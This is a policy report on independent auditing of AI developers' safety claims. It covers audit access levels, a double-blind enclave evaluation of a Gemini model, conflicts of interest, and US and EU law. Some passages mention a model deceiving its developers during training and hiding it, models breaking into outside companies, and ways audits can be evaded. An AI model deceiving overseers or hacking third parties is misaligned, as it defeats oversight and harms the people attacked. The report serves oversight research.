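Outsiders can do a lot without the developer's records, as the Epic and Active Site tests show. The Michigan researchers had the Epic model's scores and the patients' outcomes, which made their test better than a rerun of Epic's own analysis would have been. Active Site needed only volunteers, a laboratory and access to AI models. But new tests like these are replications, so they cannot show whether the developer made a mistake in its original analysis.

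Marcus had the least data to work with. OpenAI could have settled much of his dispute, without revealing anything dangerous, by releasing the 100 participants' scores and group assignments but not their answers.

These cases are too few and too unusual to show how often AI developers' claims are wrong. People chose most of them because a claim looked doubtful or something had already failed. The 2014 survey of medical reanalyses was hard to interpret for the same reason. Nobody has yet drawn a random sample of safety claims from system cards and asked the developers for the records behind them, as Siebert and colleagues did for medicines.

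## Access, independence and law for outside checks of AI developers

Anyone checking a random sample of safety claims from system cards would have to ask the developers for their records. AI has no equivalent of medicine's study reports and data-sharing platforms, so outside checkers usually have to negotiate access, and the terms largely determine what they can find.

### What a checker would need

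To check a published score, an outsider has to trace how the developer produced it. They need the transcripts and the grading code to confirm the score. They also need the exact model version and details of the tools, instructions and filters around it to know whether the score applies to the public product. They can detect selective reporting only if they see the failed, repeated and abandoned tests. If a developer dropped a test or moved a threshold, dated records and staff interviews can show who made the decision and what they knew at the time.

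A checker can find grading mistakes without reading every transcript. If graders misjudged 2% of the transcripts, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake. Showing that the mistakes favour the developer would take a larger sample. The checker, rather than the developer, has to choose the sample, and no sample can reveal runs that the developer left out of the collection.

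Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest several ways to detect such omissions, including comparing public documents with private ones, rewarding employees who report hidden work, and compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its computing power. If the records show a large block of computing that no disclosed project explains, the auditor can ask what it was for. Compute accounting is the closest thing AI has to a trial registry, but it is technically difficult and could easily miss small tests.

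An accurate check of one system can still give a misleading picture of the company. An auditor might find that a public chatbot has good safeguards while staff use a more capable internal model with fewer restrictions. A developer may also loosen a filter the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company and to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold.

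Some evidence exists only during training. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes a proposal by Apollo Research to let outsiders inspect training runs. They could test intermediate versions of a model, examine its training data and review how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo reasons that a model might start deceiving its developers midway through training and then learn to hide it, so tests of the finished model would find nothing.

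Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to write down their questions, methods and required evidence before testing, and to document any later changes. If a company withholds something essential, the evaluator should be able to report that the evidence was insufficient, so that the company gains nothing by refusing. Brundage and colleagues would go further and let auditors draw an adverse conclusion from an unjustified refusal.

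### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The level rates the strength of the audit, so even a high-level audit could conclude that a developer's safeguards are poor. Their cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
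| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of several model versions, few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Careless practices; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
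| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

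In January 2026 the group considered AAL-1 achievable and recommended it as the minimum for leading developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with large investments.

At AAL-1, auditors largely accept the company's statements, as the FDA did when ChemoCentryx gave it only the later date of database lock. Reanalysis begins at AAL-2, where auditors repeat a sample of the developer's own evaluations to verify that it ran them as described. An AAL-2 auditor might have caught the avacopan changes, because the trial's master file recorded all nine of them. But AAL-2 also relies on the assumptions that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor and that the sampled records are typical, so an auditor who sampled other files would have missed the changes.

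### The double-blind test of a Gemini model

Even when a developer and an outside evaluator both want a check to happen, it is hard to keep the test questions private. If the evaluator sends them through the developer's ordinary service, the developer receives them and might later train on them, perhaps by accident. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model itself, but it would need the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

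A test reported in August 2026 kept both the questions and the model's weights secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Brundage runs, evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model supplied by Google. MLCommons, which maintains AI benchmarks, supplied questions on weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm that no model had ever processed. OpenMined, another non-profit, provided the software. "Double-blind" here means that Google could not see the questions or the answers and AVERI could not see the weights, which differs from the term's meaning in medicine.

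The test ran in a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in working memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Anyone who knows the fingerprint of the approved software can check that the two match. The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its questions and test code.
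2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side requests the signed fingerprint and checks it.
4. If necessary, each side shares a mock version of its material so that the other can write code that works with it.
5. Both sides upload their real code and files. They may black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets, but a program checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
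6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it. Nothing runs until both have done so.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side, or sides, the two agreed on.

In the pilot, AVERI staff decrypted and graded the answers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own questions to run a second test of the same model. An earlier demonstration, in 2024, had used only five sample questions and GPT-2, a model that had long been public.

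The pilot did not fully meet its design. Rebuilding Gemini entirely from open-source parts would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and the checking program could not restrict all of it to approved operations. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits. Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they cannot build an identical copy to confirm the fingerprint because the build uses private keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the fingerprint.

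These gaps matter because the design assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not collude against the user. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the model's developer. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states without qualification that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report, half of whose 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, is more careful. There is no sign that Google tried to see the questions, but AVERI still had to trust it to some extent.

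The public did not learn how safe the model was. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with some small-scale figures, and nobody published a safety score. The fingerprint also could not show that Google's customers get the model that was audited, with the same settings. At AAL-2, auditors would test for this by comparing statistical patterns in the answers from the audited model and the one customers use.

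Encryption slows the computation by less than 5%, according to figures that Trask and colleagues cite. Legal agreements and code review took more effort. The pilot needed only one graphics processor, whereas the largest models would need many linked together.

A double-blind test collects new answers, so it does not check the tests Google ran itself. But the same equipment could run a checker's code on a developer's transcripts and release only the totals, much as medical platforms let researchers export results but not patient records. The developer would still choose which transcripts to upload, so the checker would also need a complete list of test runs.

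### Who decides what evaluators publish

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) contains excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, who must submit publications for "review and approval in writing". The contracts treat their own terms as confidential, along with anything a tester discovers by using an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI says its review protects secrets and ensures accuracy. It has approved several detailed reports, but readers cannot know what it refused to approve.

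METR negotiated better terms for an assessment of four developers in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI decided which parts of their confidential information METR could disclose but had no right to approve the report. The developers saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

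METR acknowledges that, under this arrangement, any company could have left without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. It also says that it mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. To preserve good relations, it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A company with no editorial rights can therefore still influence a report if the evaluator wants to be invited back.

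The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of research organisations that includes METR and AVERI, wrote AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Brundage and colleagues, payment must not depend on the findings, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest and be free to choose their own methods.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AEF-1 standard has large loopholes. He says that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Better drafting could close these gaps. He also objects that AEF-1 cannot stop an evaluator from worrying about future access. That problem is harder to fix while developers can choose who gets access.

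In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company with access like an employee's. The AI Evaluator Forum responded on 18 September with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the developer. It also calls for companies to embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree.

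The dispute over publication became public within weeks. Stan (2026) reported on 13 October, in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, that both companies had sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they worried about trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Whether Accenture meets the Forum's conditions depends on what other business it does with Anthropic.

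OpenAI's November agreements involve four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says they fulfil a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

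A useful agreement would go beyond promising that evaluators may publish "results" and specify who decides what counts as a trade secret, whether the report must mark every redaction, and whether the evaluator may announce that a company ended the work early. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer could also undermine an assessment by controlling the evaluators' notes and records.

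### Who pays and who chooses

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, and says that this compensation never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but an evaluator that wants another contract still has a reason to please the client. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits can turn into "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for work from the companies they judge, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

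Financial auditors usually limit how much of their income comes from one client, often to 10 or 15%. AI evaluators would find this hard because there are so few leading developers. An evaluator that earned all its income equally from five of them would get 20% from each.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. Pooling the money weakens the link between an evaluator's favourable report and its next payment. But the Frontier Model Forum is the developers' own industry body, so someone else would need to choose the evaluators. Brundage has suggested a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research. Medtronic paid for the reviews of its bone-growth protein but did not select the reviewers.

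Insurers could also pay for audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Other options include a regulator's fund, a levy on the industry and fees from businesses that use AI in sensitive work. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on which would work best and recommend none in particular.

AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, and it took no payment for the Gemini test. It does accept free credits to use models from six companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Evaluators need access to models to do their work, and credits are a weaker tie than a salary, but they are worth money and a company could withdraw them.

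Charitable funding can also create conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that many evaluators depend on charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and careers to do the most good, and that these charities and their donors have ties to the AI industry. An evaluator that takes no money from developers could therefore still depend on a donor who owns shares in one.

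### Shared staff and outlook

Evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of specialists. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of leading models. Brundage himself used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, a former OpenAI adviser who now runs Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum.

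Former employees know which records exist and which questions are awkward, so excluding them would weaken audits. But they may trust old colleagues too readily, or hope to return to the company. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit. Where a long wait would exclude too many experts, recent employees could do narrow technical work under someone else's direction.

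An outlook shared by evaluators and developers is harder to regulate. Kalkar and colleagues cite research warning of a "monoculture" in which the two groups know the same people and think about AI risk in similar ways. They fear that evaluators will concentrate on catastrophes and neglect everyday harms, such as a faulty system for screening job applicants. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism.

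The ties that critics describe could lead an evaluator to go easy on friends at a developer or to exaggerate dangers that its donors care about. The critics have shown that the ties exist but not that they have changed a finding. Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest, since some work for evaluation organisations that would gain from a broader market. The Study 329 reanalysts had strong prior views too, but readers could test their work because they published the data. AI evaluators usually cannot publish theirs, so their independence matters more. It would help to have a second team with different funders and expertise judge the same records.

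### Developers' objections

Developers have good reasons to restrict access, since every additional person with access adds some risk. A thief who obtained a model's weights could run it without safeguards, and someone might learn how to make a weapon from transcripts of biological tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, and that different people see different parts of the evidence. Companies already use similar arrangements when they examine each other's secrets before a merger.

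Anthropic says it cannot publish everything because some information would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, such as how it uses its computing power. This is a reason to limit publication but not to exclude outside evaluators, whom Anthropic itself presents as the solution. It is less clear who should settle disagreements about secrecy. Europe's medicines regulator makes drug companies justify each commercial redaction, while METR had to decide for itself how hard to push back. Kalkar and colleagues propose a neutral arbitration body with binding powers.

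Speed is a harder problem, because an AAL-2 audit takes months and some models are current for only ten weeks. Brundage and colleagues would review things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year, and add shorter checks for each release. A certificate would lapse when the system changed significantly. Apollo argues that inspecting a training run doesn't have to delay a release, because it can happen during training. Tests of the final version still take time, and developers set the deadlines for them. SecureBio had four days before it gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra.

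Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest companies. A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue would spend about 0.1% of it on an AAL-1 audit and 0.2% on a $1 million AAL-2 audit, plus its own staff's time. The same expense could stop a start-up from releasing a product, which is a reason to exempt small firms. The shortage of qualified evaluators may limit audits more than cost does.

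Some experiments are too large for outsiders to repeat. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it retrained them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It then gave outside reviewers its methods and results instead of asking them to redo the work. The reviewers' comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which suggestions it rejected and why. This review resembled reanalysis more closely than most outside tests do and cost far less than a replication, although OpenAI chose the reviewers and the material they received.

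The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* supports third-party assessments "where appropriate". If each developer decides when an assessment is appropriate, the least careful developer can decide that it doesn't need one.

### What the law requires

The table covers the main American laws and bills and the EU's code for general-purpose AI. For every American entry except SB 53, "none listed" means that Kalkar and colleagues mention no such rule in their October 2026 overview, though the full text of the law or bill may contain one. IVO stands for independent verification organisation.

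| Law or bill | Does it compel an audit? | Does it release data? | Does it protect checkers? | Does it punish false statements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No | Safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments, not raw records | Protects certain employees who report dangers, not outside evaluators | Yes, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
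| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | No; lets evaluators apply for official IVO status | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| California AB 1405, enacted September 2026 | No; requires AI auditors to register by 2029 | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 for large developers | A summary of the audit | None listed | None listed |
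| Connecticut HB 5222, passed May 2026 | No; voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, voluntary | Yes for signatories, if they can find a qualified evaluator | To evaluators and regulators, not the public | Signatories promise not to retaliate against good-faith testing under its monitoring rules | Not by itself, but the EU AI Act allows fines for misleading regulators |
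| Great American AI Act, federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Yes, twice a year | None listed | Shields IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct | None listed |
| FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress July 2026 | Yes, twice a year for very large developers | None listed | None listed | None listed |

The Illinois law is the only one enacted in the United States that requires an audit. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the auditor must be "competent" and "financially independent". But the developer commissions the audit, so it can still choose an auditor it expects to be lenient. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the EU code when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January. Companies have an incentive to sign because signatories are presumed to comply with the EU AI Act, but a company that doesn't sign may try to show compliance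 in other ways.

California's SB 53 prohibits developers from materially misleading the public about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Such a ban works best alongside audits, because someone has to find the evidence that a statement was false. Amgen defended the avacopan application by saying that none of its statements was untrue, which also shows how much can depend on what an application leaves out.

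Connecticut's pilot mainly rewards developers. A company that passes a check can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also a reason to prefer a lenient evaluator.

The federal proposals would make regular checks compulsory, but the Great American AI Act would also override some state laws. If Congress weakened the Act's audit provisions during negotiations, developers could face less checking than the states would have required. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would allow government action only when an evaluation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as an attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

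Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, support the FRONTIER bill. Freedman runs the campaign group Fathom. They point out that the public learned of last summer's hacking incidents only because the companies disclosed them. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. An audit every six months might also have missed the break-ins if the auditors only ran new tests. An outside auditor could search old records, as Anthropic did, if the law guaranteed access to them.

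People who test models without an invitation have little protection. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that they risk losing access to the model or receiving legal threats. It cites calls for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. Brundage and colleagues would limit this protection to those who follow established good practice, so that it does not excuse reckless testing.

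### Can anyone reanalyse an audit summary?

The summary that Illinois will require cannot support a reanalysis. A reader could compare it with the system card and notice a contradiction, but could not regrade a transcript, recalculate a score or find a discarded test. Even the company's far more detailed report on Study 329 was not enough to recheck the drug's harms.

The auditor may be able to reanalyse the developer's records, and a good audit would include this. Everyone else then has to trust the auditor as well as the developer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their work well enough for another auditor or an oversight body to reproduce it. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full record to an oversight body and let a separate panel of evaluators examine disputed findings. The public would receive a statement of the scope, result and limits. This would allow a second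 analysis without publishing dangerous material, although an ordinary researcher still could not start one.

The EU's Digital Services Act already lets researchers request data from large online platforms if they show that the data are necessary and proportionate to their work. The company may object and propose an alternative, but it cannot ignore the request. A similar rule for AI could let approved researchers ask for the transcripts behind a particular safety claim and analyse them in a secure room.

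Outside checks won't work if the records no longer exist. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years any information they redact from their published safety documents, but this may not cover the transcripts behind those documents. The first avacopan result came to light more than five years after the trial's statisticians calculated it, and only because the company still had the emails and files.
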